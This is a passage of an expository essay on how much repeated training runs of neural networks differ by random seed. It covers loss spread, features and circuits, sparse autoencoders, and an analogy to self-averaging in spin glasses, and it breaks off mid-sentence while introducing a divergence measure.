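# Self-averaging and seed dependence: what repeated training runs of a neural network share

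## What a random seed changes in a trained network

To train a neural network, a program first sets the network's adjustable parameters, called weights, to values drawn from a random number generator. It then changes the weights little by little until the network does some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. The generator's starting number, called the random seed, determines the values it draws. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore repeat a training recipe, changing only the seed, and compare the two resulting networks.

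Repeated training runs of a network reach almost the same error score, the usual measure of success. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports three training runs of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on its own random sample of a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The final error scores were 2.97713, 2.97733 and 2.97594, a spread of less than 0.05%. The error score seems to be what physicists call a self-averaging quantity, one that has nearly the same value in almost every large system of a given kind. It is much less clear whether such networks also detect the same properties of a text and use them in the same way.

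### Training and loss

A training recipe has four ingredients, on the account that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give. There is an architecture, a function $f(x;\theta)$ that turns an input $x$ into an output with the help of the weights $\theta$. There is a dataset. There is an objective, the loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, which measures how badly the network does on the data. And there is a learning rule, in its simplest form

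$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}).$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. Each starting weight is typically drawn separately from a bell curve, $\theta_i^{(0)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\alpha_{\text{init}}^2)$. A run is one complete training from such a start.

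For a language model the loss is an average over the tokens $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of a text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A loss of 2.977 corresponds to a probability of about one in twenty, in the geometric mean.

Two networks can have the same average loss but predict individual tokens differently. On a text of two tokens, for example, one network might give the first token a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.4, while another gives the first 0.4 and the second 0.1. Real runs differ somewhat in this way. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but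 the runs agreed only moderately on individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, settled at about 0.5.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that in the same family of models, the runs' predictions grow less alike between roughly step 256 and step 2,000 of training, even as the loss keeps falling. All the runs get closer to the statistics of the text, but in different ways. Runs of the larger models then slowly become more alike again, while runs of the smallest hardly do.

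### Activations, neurons, features and circuits

These comparisons concern outputs. Comparing what happens inside the networks requires a few terms. A network computes in layers. Each layer contains many neurons, and each neuron produces one number. The list of those numbers for a given input is the layer's activation vector. If the layer has $d$ neurons, this vector is a point in $d$-dimensional space.

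It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing, but many do not. They are active in contexts whose meanings have nothing to do with one another, which is why many researchers now look for meaning in directions of the activation space instead. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "furriness": if the activation vector reaches far along a certain direction, the network is representing the input as strongly involving fur. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) writes the idea as a sum,

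$$a_\ell(x) = \sum_{i} f_{\ell,i}(x)\,\phi_{\ell,i},$$

in which $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation vector of layer $\ell$, each $\phi_{\ell,i}$ is a fixed direction, and the number $f_{\ell,i}(x)$ measures how strongly the corresponding property is present in the input. If the directions are almost perpendicular, a layer can hold more of them than it has neurons. The name for this is superposition.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, and researchers often take it to be a direction in the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticizes the inconsistent use of the word, which some authors apply to the property (a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge) and others to the neuron or direction that carries it. The difference matters when comparing two runs, because two networks could represent the same property in quite different ways. *Understanding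 AI from the Inside* (2026) holds that a structure in activation space represents a concept only if it predicts the concept and also has a causal bearing on it. It adds that such a structure may be only one of several representations of the concept in the network. If so, failing to find one particular direction in a second network does not show that the concept is missing there.

Features operate in circuits, sets of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes an unusually clear one, which closes a string in Python code with the matching quotation mark, single or double. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark, one for the presence of a quote and one for its type. A later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

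Circuits can differ between runs that behave alike. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined five language models that share the architecture of GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, and differ only in seed. The models had to name the recipient in sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", and all five were at least 98.9% accurate. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of attention heads (components that move information from one position in the text to another) whose activations, when transplanted from a second sentence, change the model's answer to match that sentence. For the transplant to succeed more than 95% of the time, some models needed two heads and others three.

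### What the seed controls

What a seed controls varies between studies. In *PolyPythias*, a new seed changes the starting weights and the make-up of the batches, the groups of text that the network processes between updates. The training code shuffles the documents before cutting them into sequences, so a new seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) likewise uses one seed for starting weights and data order. *Signal and Noise* (2025) estimates the effect of each from a separate set of runs. The three runs with losses near 2.977 differed in which texts went into the pool.

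The model seed is the number that fixes a network's starting weights and usually the order of its training data. All the runs that one training recipe can produce with different seeds form an ensemble. Fehlauer and colleagues describe this ensemble as a probability distribution $p(\theta)$ over final weights, induced by the architecture and optimization procedure together. Each run is one sample from this distribution.

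A property is typical if almost every member of the ensemble has it, so a few runs may lack it. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among their fifty runs, both with sudden spikes in the loss. Both occurred at the largest size, which had only ten runs, so the outlier rate was 4% overall but 20% at that size. Ten runs are too few to tell whether such outliers are rare, and for most recipes nobody has trained even ten.

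### Sparse autoencoders and cosine similarity

A trained network does not come with a list of its feature directions. A common tool for finding candidates is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it takes an activation vector $h$ with $d$ entries and computes

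$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first formula is the encoder. It turns $h$ into a longer list $z$ of $F$ numbers, and the function $\sigma$ makes sure that none is negative and most are zero. The second is the decoder, which tries to rebuild $h$ from the few numbers that remain. If $e_i$ stands for the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder's output is

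$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i\,e_i,$$

which, apart from the constant, has the same form as the sum over features above. Each of the $F$ units is a latent, with $e_i$ as its direction, and the whole collection is the dictionary. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on $z$, weighted by $\alpha \geq 0$. Other designs enforce sparsity directly. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues gave each dictionary 16,384 latents and allowed 64 to be active at a time.

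A latent is only a candidate feature. The formula favors a sparse and accurate description of the activations, but it has no term for whether the network uses the latents' directions. The description also need not be unique, because, as *PhysSAE* (2026) points out, infinitely many dictionaries can do equally well on reconstruction and sparsity.

To check whether two dictionaries contain the same latent, one compares directions, and the standard measure is cosine similarity:

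$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. A common threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions are very unlikely to meet this threshold in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because they are nearly always close to perpendicular. With $d = 768$, the width of GPT-2 small, their cosine similarity is usually within a few hundredths of zero.

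### Retraining the model and retraining the dictionary

An SAE is itself a network with random starting weights, so it has its own seed, called the dictionary seed. This makes two experiments possible, and their results are easy to confuse.

Changing the model seed means training the language model again, as van der Wal's group did, while changing the dictionary seed leaves the language model unchanged. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several SAEs on one finished model, Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Only the SAEs' starting weights differed. Some latents recurred, including one for percent signs after numbers and one for adverbs like "often" and "sometimes". Another latent in the first dictionary was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. That description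 scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automatic test of how well it predicts the latent's activity. Yet the latent's assigned partner in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it, and was active on short strings of characters inside longer words.

This mismatch must come from the dictionaries, because there was only one language model, so it is not evidence that separately trained language models have different features. If every dictionary for one model contained the same latents, that would show that the method is repeatable, but a second model might still have other features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats agreement between decompositions with different seeds as "suggestive" that the method has found the right objects. That wording seems right, since a method with a constant bias would also give consistent results across seeds.

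Even the dictionary seed means different things in different studies. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), it determined both the SAE's starting weights and the text samples used for training and evaluation, whereas Paulo and Belrose held the text constant.

Using SAEs to compare two separately trained models mixes both kinds of variation. The models also have no common activation space, so the cosine does not apply directly as it does to two dictionaries for one model. For example, reordering the neurons of a layer and rearranging the connecting weights to match leaves the network's function exactly the same but changes the coordinates of its directions.

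*PhysSAE* shows how to separate the two sources. It studies small networks that solve equations from physics, with several model seeds for each equation and three SAEs with different dictionary seeds for each network. Individual latents were not stable across dictionaries, but a summary measure of how localized the causal effects are was stable across the separately trained networks. The paper concludes that this localization is a property of the networks and does not depend on any one dictionary.

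### Weaver's two kinds of complexity

Statistical physics is founded on the observation that a whole can be predictable when its parts are not. Warren Weaver's *Science and Complexity* (1948) explains this with a billiard table. Nineteenth-century mechanics can follow one ball and, with growing difficulty, two or three, but ten or fifteen are unmanageable in practice. With millions of balls, the problem becomes easier again if one asks instead how many balls hit a given stretch of rail per second, or how far a ball rolls on average before another hits it. Weaver called this disorganized complexity. Each ball's path is erratic, but the averages are orderly and become more exact as the number of balls grows. The same principle lets a telephone exchange predict its load, and lets a life insurance company stay solvent without knowing when any particular customer will die.

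The method works only for some starting conditions, as Weaver illustrated with the same table. If the balls start in a row parallel to one rail and all move exactly perpendicular to the row, they never collide with one another, and the usual averages are wrong.

Weaver thought that most of the hard problems of biology and social science fail this condition. He asked what makes an evening primrose open when it does, what a gene is, what the price of wheat depends on, and how to explain the behavior of a labor union. The many factors in such systems are "interrelated into an organic whole", so averaging over their relations discards what needs explaining. A system has organized complexity when the particular arrangement of its variables matters, however many there are.

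Some properties of a trained network seem to be self-averaging, while others seem to depend on the specific arrangement of its parts. The loss behaves like an average over many parts, so it changes little from seed to seed. Simon and colleagues base much of their case for a theory of deep learning on regularities of this kind, and they expect the theory to deal mainly in coarse aggregate statistics and average-case predictions. The circuit that closes a Python string seems to depend much more on its specific arrangement, since it stops working when its connections are shuffled.

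But the row of billiard balls also suggests that an organized system can still be predictable statistically. The usual averages fail for the row because hardly any arrangement of millions of balls looks like it. If somebody set up the same row every evening, it would be typical of those evenings, and "no collisions" would be a safe prediction. Training could have a similar effect if it led nearly every random start to the same features. Researchers call the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features universality (physicists use the word for a likeness between different materials near a phase transition).

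A statistical theory describes what is typical of an ensemble of trained networks, so what it can predict about a learned feature depends on how often that feature appears across runs. If a feature for percent signs appears in almost every run, the theory could predict its presence. If it appears in a third of the runs, the theory can predict at most that fraction, and anyone who wants to know whether a particular network has the feature will have to inspect that network.

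## Self-averaging and its failures in disordered systems

Two pieces of a copper-manganese alloy have their manganese atoms in different places, but physicists expect both to respond equally strongly per gram to a magnetic field. *Spin Glasses* describes this expectation as a traditional tenet: if two samples have the same composition and preparation, the mean over all possible samples should be a good guide to either. Self-averaging is the exact form of this idea, and some quantities are not self-averaging.

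### The definition and the 1/N law

Suppose that one recipe produces many samples, each with $N$ parts and its own random details. Let $X$ be a quantity that one can measure in every sample, such as the energy. Its mean over the samples is $[X]$, and its variance is $V_X = [(X-[X])^2]$. Wiseman and Domany (1995), in *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*, call $X$ self-averaging if

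$$R_X = \frac{V_X}{[X]^2} \to 0 \quad \text{as } N \to \infty.$$

The square root of $R_X$ is the relative spread, which is the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean. (If the mean is zero, this ratio is undefined, and the test is whether the variance of $X$ divided by the number of parts, taken as a single quantity, goes to zero as the system grows.) Theorists usually compute a mean over all samples, but an experimenter has a single piece of metal. If $X$ self-averages, one large piece is enough to test the theory.

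The simplest case is a sum of $N$ independent parts, $X = x_1 + \dots + x_N$, each with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. Means add, so $[X] = N\mu$. Variances of independent quantities add too, so $V_X = Ns^2$. Therefore

$$R_X = \frac{Ns^2}{N^2\mu^2} = \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{s^2}{\mu^2}.$$

If each part's spread is as large as its mean, then $s = \mu$, and 10,000 parts give $R_X = 1/10{,}000$, a relative spread of 1%. Reducing the relative spread to 0.1% takes a million parts. The average per part has the same relative spread as $X$, because dividing $X$ by $N$ changes its mean and its spread by the same factor.

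The parts of a real sample influence one another. To account for this, Wiseman and Domany repeat an argument by the physicist Brout, which divides the sample into $n$ blocks, each much wider than the distance over which the parts affect one another. The blocks are then nearly independent, and $R_X$ falls as $1/n$. Since the number of blocks grows in proportion to the sample's size, $R_X$ is still inversely proportional to that size, but the effective number of parts is smaller.

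Brout's argument fails if the influence reaches across the whole sample. Let every pair of parts have the same correlation $\rho$. Then

$$R_X = \frac{s^2}{\mu^2}\left(\frac{1-\rho}{N} + \rho\right),$$

which tends to $\rho s^2/\mu^2$ and never reaches zero. With $s = \mu$ and a correlation of only 0.01, the relative spread of 10,000 parts is 10%, and adding more parts hardly lowers it. Any random influence that all parts share has this effect.

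### A magnet cooled without a field

A simple model of a magnet consists of $N$ spins $\sigma_i$, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and its energy is lower when neighboring spins have the same sign. The magnetization per spin is $M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i$. In a hot magnet, about half the spins are $+1$, so $M$ is close to zero. Below the Curie temperature, most spins have the same sign, so $M$ settles near $+m$ or $-m$, where $m$ depends on the temperature.

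Without an external field, the sign of $M$ is random. Over many coolings, $M$ has a mean of zero and a variance of about $m^2$, however large the magnet is, so it does not self-average.

This failure is due only to symmetry. Reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so the two outcomes differ only in sign, and the size $|M|$ does self-average. According to *Spin Glasses*, an infinitesimal field is enough to remove one of them.

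Reordering the neurons within a layer of a neural network is a symmetry of this kind, so a comparison between networks can reveal other differences only if it allows for reordering.

### Overlaps in a spin glass

In a spin glass the interactions are random as well. The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, named after two physicists, couples every pair of $N$ spins and has the energy

$$H = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j.$$

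Each coupling $J_{ij}$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/N$ and stays fixed while the spins change. A positive coupling favors equal signs for its two spins, and a negative one favors opposite signs. The couplings cannot all be satisfied at once. For example, if they favor equal signs for spins 1 and 2 and for spins 2 and 3, but opposite signs for spins 1 and 3, no arrangement satisfies all three.

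The model's free energy is $F = -kT\log Z$, where $T$ is the temperature, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-H/kT}$ over all $2^N$ arrangements. It combines how low the energies are with how many arrangements have them. *Equilibrium statistical mechanics of frustrated spin glasses; a survey of mathematical results* includes a theorem that the variance of the free energy per spin tends to zero at every temperature. The internal energy also self-averages. *Finite size corrections in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2007) predicts that the total internal energy varies between samples by an amount of order $N^{1/6}$, and its simulations agree. Since the total grows like $N$, the relative spread falls like $N^{-5/6}$, faster than the $N^{-1/2}$ for independent parts.

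*Replica symmetry breaking and the nature of the spin glass phase* (Mézard, Parisi and colleagues, 1984) starts from a picture in which the model has many equilibrium states, or valleys, at low temperature. These states have different spin arrangements but nearly the same free energy, and the barriers between them grow without limit as $N$ grows. A large sample that starts in one state therefore stays there.

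The overlap measures how alike two arrangements are. Panchenko (2007), in *On differentiability of the Parisi formula*, writes it as

$$R_{1,2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^1\sigma_i^2,$$

where the upper index tells the two arrangements apart. A spin contributes $+1$ if it has the same sign in both and $-1$ if it does not. Two arrangements of ten spins that match in eight places have an overlap of $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$. Identical arrangements have an overlap of 1, opposite ones $-1$, and unrelated ones about 0. For lists of $+1$ and $-1$, this is exactly the cosine similarity with which researchers compare the latents of two dictionaries.

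In an equilibrium state the spins still fluctuate, so one uses the average $m_i^\alpha$ of spin $i$ in state $\alpha$. The overlap of states $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is $q_{\alpha\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i^\alpha m_i^\beta$. Now pick two states at random, each with a probability equal to its weight $W_\alpha$, the share of time that the system would spend there if it could cross every barrier. The probability of each possible overlap is then

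$$P_J(q) = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} W_\alpha W_\beta\,\delta(q-q_{\alpha\beta}),$$

where $\delta$ stands for a spike at a single value. For the ordinary magnet this distribution has two equal spikes, at $+m^2$ and $-m^2$, and every large magnet has the same two.

The overlap distribution of a Sherrington-Kirkpatrick sample has several spikes. *Ordering and Broken Symmetry in Short-Ranged Spin Glasses* explains that most of them move and change height when the couplings are redrawn, however large $N$ is. Only the two outermost spikes, which come from the overlap of a state with itself or its mirror image, stay in place for almost every sample. Averaging over all sets of couplings smears the other spikes into a continuous band, which no individual sample has.

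Mézard and colleagues calculated how large this variation is. Let $Y$ be the probability that two randomly picked states have an overlap above some chosen value, and let $y$ be its mean over samples. If the chosen value is so high that only a state paired with itself exceeds it, $Y$ is simply the sum of the squared weights. A sample with weights 0.9 and 0.1 has $Y = 0.82$, and one with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has $Y = 0.38$. The variance of $Y$ comes out as

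$$V_Y = \frac{y(1-y)}{3}$$

in the limit of infinitely many spins. For $y = 0.7$ the spread is about 0.26. The mean is also a poor guide to individual samples, since the most probable value of $Y$ is 1.

The free energy per spin can agree closely between samples even though the states' weights do not, because a state's weight is proportional to $e^{-F_\alpha/kT}$, where $F_\alpha$ is its total free energy. If two states of a sample with 10,000 spins differ in total free energy by $kT$, the difference per spin is a negligible ten-thousandth of $kT$, but one state has 2.7 times the weight of the other. Mézard, Parisi and Virasoro (1985) found in *Random free energies in spin glasses* that the states' free energies behave like independent random numbers with an exponential distribution. The gaps between the lowest ones do not grow with $N$, so a few states carry most of the weight, and their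 weights vary randomly from sample to sample.

These calculations rely on the replica method, which averages over couplings by using imaginary copies of the system and was not rigorous at the time. *Some Exact Results on the Ultrametric Overlap Distribution in Mean Field Spin Glass Models* recounts that Pastur and Shcherbina rigorously proved in 1991 that if a suitably chosen order parameter self-averaged, the model would have the solution that Sherrington and Kirkpatrick first proposed. An order parameter is one of the few summary numbers from which a statistical theory computes a system's large-scale behavior. At low temperature the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick solution gives a negative entropy, which is impossible because entropy here is the logarithm of a number of arrangements, and that number is at least one. The order parameter therefore does not self-average at low temperature.

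Panchenko proved a stronger version for a family of related models. Without an external field, the mean overlap is zero by symmetry, but below the transition its mean square stays above zero. An ordinary magnet also meets this condition, because its overlap can be either $+m^2$ or $-m^2$. Panchenko's theorem therefore rules out only an overlap that settles on one value. This is a weaker result than the claim by Mézard and colleagues that the whole distribution changes from sample to sample.

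Mézard and Parisi (1984), in *Self-averaging correlation functions in the mean field theory of spin glasses*, list the free energy, the internal energy and the magnetization as self-averaging, and the weights, the overlaps and the magnetic susceptibility as not self-averaging. Susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a field, and one would expect two pieces of an alloy to agree on it. Even closely related quantities can differ in whether they self-average. Mézard and Parisi projected the spins onto an eigenvector of the coupling matrix (one of the matrix's special directions). The thermal average of the squared projection self-averages, but the square of the average projection does not. An aggregate quantity therefore does not necessarily self-average, and one has to check each quantity separately.

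Physicists dispute whether real spin glasses behave like this. Their atoms interact mainly over short distances, and in a rival theory they have just one pair of mirror-image states, as the ordinary magnet does. *Non-Mean-Field Behavior of Realistic Spin Glasses* argues that even if they have many states, the overlaps cannot have the structure found in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. That model still shows that the energy can be self-averaging even when the arrangements differ by more than a symmetry.

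### Typicality, ergodicity, universality and low variance

A self-averaging quantity has a typical value. By Chebyshev's inequality, the fraction of samples that deviate from the mean by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it is at most $R_X/\varepsilon^2$. With $R_X = 1/10{,}000$, at most 4% of samples are more than 5% off. But a quantity can have a typical value without being self-averaging. Suppose $X$ equals $N$ in a fraction $1/N$ of samples and 1 in the rest. As $N$ grows, the value 1 becomes more typical, but the mean approaches 2 and $R_X$ grows without limit. Rare training runs with an exploding loss could distort a mean in the same way.

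The two ideas coincide for a property that a sample either has or lacks. If $X$ is 1 when a sample has the property and 0 when it doesn't, and $p$ is the share of samples that have it, then $R_X = (1-p)/p$, which tends to 0 only if $p$ tends to 1. A feature has $R_X = 2$ at every size where a third of all runs learn it.

Quantities that vary from sample to sample can still satisfy a relation that holds across samples. The overlaps between states in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model vary in this way, but Mézard and colleagues found that for any three states of a sample, at least two of the three overlaps are equal with probability one.

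A single system is ergodic if, given long enough, it passes through all its accessible states in the right proportions, so that an average over time equals an average over states. A large magnet below the Curie temperature is not ergodic, because it stays at $+m$ or at $-m$, even though it contains no random couplings. Mézard and Parisi remark that in the spin glass, the loss of ergodicity and the variation between samples are "tightly mixed".

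In physics, universality means that different materials share the same critical exponents, the numbers that describe how their properties change near a phase transition. Universality can hold where self-averaging fails. In *Lack of Self Averaging and Finite Size Scaling in Critical Disordered Systems*, Wiseman and Domany (1998) simulated magnets on a cubic lattice with a random 20% of the sites empty, at the temperature where magnetization first appears. They used more than a thousand random samples at each of five sizes, up to 64 sites on a side. At the transition temperature, the influence of one spin on others extends across the sample, so Brout's blocks are no longer independent. As the samples grew, the relative variance of the susceptibility leveled off at a constant above zero. It leveled off at the same constant with 40% of the sites empty, so this measure of the failure of self-averaging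 was universal across the two dilutions.

A small spread at one size does not establish self-averaging. In the same simulations, Wiseman and Domany took each sample's highest susceptibility, at whatever temperature it occurred. This distribution was about 70 times narrower, but its width also leveled off at a constant as the samples grew. Similarly, a spread of less than 0.05% among the losses of three language models of one size shows only that the variance is low at that size. Self-averaging would require the relative spread to keep shrinking as the models grow.

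### Frozen disorder and the starting point

In a spin glass, the couplings between spins are random but stay fixed while the spins change, so physicists call them frozen, or quenched, disorder. The training data play the same role for a neural network, since they stay fixed while the weights change. They determine the loss as a function of the weights, just as the couplings determine the energy as a function of the spins. A seed sets the starting weights and usually the order of the data, neither of which changes the loss function over the whole dataset.

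Physicists make the same division in the Hopfield network, a model of memory in which $N$ neurons with values $+1$ and $-1$ interact through couplings built from $K$ stored patterns. *The infinite volume limit of the Hopfield neural networks in the replica-symmetric regime*, by Agliari, Barra and colleagues, treats the patterns as frozen disorder and lets the neurons' values change. Earlier work had proved that the free energy self-averages over the patterns for any number of patterns per neuron. To compute its value, Agliari and colleagues still have to assume that the order parameters converge to their means as $N$ grows.

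To speak of self-averaging over seeds is to extend the term. There is a precedent, since Wiseman and Domany mention that other physicists had already used it for fluctuations over time in systems without any frozen disorder. But the two kinds of randomness need separate treatment. If $D$ stands for the data and $S$ for the seed, the total variance of a quantity splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_S(X \mid D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathrm{E}_S[X \mid D]\big).$$

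The first term is the variation between seeds on one dataset, averaged over datasets. The second is the variation between datasets after averaging over seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues trained ten runs per model size on one collection of documents, so their results are evidence about the first term. The three runs with losses near 2.977 each used a different sample of text, so the data contributed to their spread.

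A theorem that the free energy self-averages does not directly apply to seeds, because the free energy sums over all spin configurations and does not depend on a starting point. The closest physical counterpart of a seed is the chance fluctuation that decides the sign of the magnetization when a magnet cools. Two training runs on the same data are like two states of one spin glass, and the similarity of their features is like the overlap between those states. The comparison is loose, because the state weights $W_\alpha$ describe a system in equilibrium, whereas training takes a finite number of descent steps and may reach some solutions far more often than others with the same loss.

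### What N means for a network

The definition refers to a size that grows. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model this is the number of spins, but a network has several sizes.

A larger test set brings each run's measured loss closer to that run's true loss, but it does not bring the true losses of two runs closer together. We therefore cannot answer the question by taking $N$ to be the number of test examples, even though the loss is an average over them.

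Physicists who study the perceptron, a single artificial neuron, let $N$ be the number of its inputs, as in *Neural Networks* (Horner and Kühn, 1996). This choice suits a neuron that adds up $N$ incoming signals, but it is less natural for a language model, because English stays the same when the model gets larger.

Width, the number of neurons in a layer, is a closer analogue of the number of spins, and an experimenter can vary it. A test of self-averaging in width would have to state whether the amount of data and the length of training stay fixed or grow too. The same kind of choice matters in the Hopfield network, which can behave like a spin glass if the number of patterns grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but not if it grows more slowly. Theorems about self-averaging in learning likewise hold only in a stated limit.

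If the loss were a sum of separate contributions from the structures that the network has learned, the number of structures would be the $N$ in the 1/N law. This number is the hardest size to measure, because counting structures requires a rule for when two of them are the same. Unequal contributions reduce the effective number. For example, if one structure accounts for half of the loss, its variation persists however many small ones the network adds.

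The presence of one particular feature is a yes-or-no outcome in each run, not a sum over parts whose variations could cancel. Its relative variance depends only on $p$, the share of runs that learn the feature. Finding out whether $p$ approaches 1 as size increases requires repeated training at several sizes.

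## Why runs with different seeds reach nearly the same loss

Few researchers have measured how much a language model's loss depends on its seed, because each measurement requires several full training runs. For this reason, *SPICE* (2026), a study of language-model training across many machines, reports a single run per configuration and cites other studies that do the same. Existing measurements show that the dependence is small, at least among runs that converge.

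### The measured spread

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained a language model with 300 million parameters five times, with new starting weights and a new data order each time. The standard deviation of the losses was 0.0082, about 0.2% of such a model's loss of 3.57. It was 0.0076 across five more runs that differed only in their starting weights, and 0.0072 across another five that differed only in data order.

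If the two kinds of randomness contributed independently, varying both should give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0076^2+0.0072^2} \approx 0.0105$. The measured value is lower, although an estimate from five runs is only accurate to within about a third. One explanation is that any small disturbance produces nearly the full variation, so a second adds little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2024) supports this for image classifiers. Jordan repeated an experiment by Summers and Dinneen, who had found that changing one bit of the starting weights makes two runs disagree as much as using a new seed does.

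Other language models show spreads of similar size. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* reports a deviation of 0.0027 over five seeds of a 50-million-parameter model, and attributes almost none of it to the limited size of the test text. *SPICE* cites a deviation of at most 0.011 over four seeds at 134 million parameters. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, the deviation among models trained on three different samples of text was 0.0002 with batches of 32 sequences and 0.003 with batches of 256. We can't tell from these figures whether the spread shrinks as models grow, because the amount of data, the batch size and the meaning of "seed" change along with the model size.

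The evidence for image classifiers is older and more plentiful. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained ten copies of the network WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The mean accuracy was 81.51%, with a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. A version one fifth as wide had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, the wide network varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points compared with 0.14 for the narrow one. Ten runs per network are too few to establish a trend with width.

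Even these small deviations overstate how much the networks differ in quality. Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.149 points on the 10,000 test images. He then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so nearly all of their advantage was luck with particular images. To remove this luck, Jordan estimates the variance of the true error rate, the rate on an unlimited supply of similar images, as

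$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_i)\right).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_S$ is a run's error rate on the $n$ test images, and $\mathrm{err}_i$ is 1 if the run gets image $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. The subtracted sum is the variance that would arise if a run's errors on different images were independent. After this subtraction, the true standard deviation is only 0.033 points for runs trained for 64 passes through the data, compared with 0.52 points after 4 passes, so the runs become nearly equally good only late in training.

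### Failed runs and uneven benchmarks

Some runs do not converge. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model the size of GPT-2 small eight times, changing only the starting weights and the data order. Five runs reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The standard deviation of the loss is about 0.014 across the five good runs and about 0.25 across all eight.

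Oskin used an ordinary recipe, but the failure rate was far higher than the two outliers in fifty that van der Wal and colleagues found. In the failed runs, the activations of the early layers occupied far fewer directions than in the converged runs. The participation ratio, which measures this, was between 30 and 46 in the failed runs and between 98 and 107 in the converged ones. The claim that loss varies little between seeds therefore applies only to runs that converge.

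Scores on particular tasks vary more between runs than the loss does. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a model with 400 million parameters five times and found a mean benchmark score of 0.154 with a standard deviation of 0.004, a relative spread of 2.5%. The relative spread of the loss in Kim and colleagues' model was roughly a tenth of that. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters differed greatly in accuracy on several benchmarks, even with the data order fixed, while their perplexity on Wikipedia text varied relatively little.

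Scores on individual benchmarks can also vary more between seeds than their average does. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters, whose average scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Their scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, differed by 1.6 points. As a result, the apparent effect of an extra training stage on grammar changed from −0.3 points with one seed to +0.9 with another. Some of this variation may be the luck with test questions that Jordan describes, which none of the three studies separates from real differences in ability.

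### Equal scores and unequal behavior

Averages hide differences within a text as well. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the complete probability distributions that two runs $\theta$ and $\theta'$ give for the next token. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

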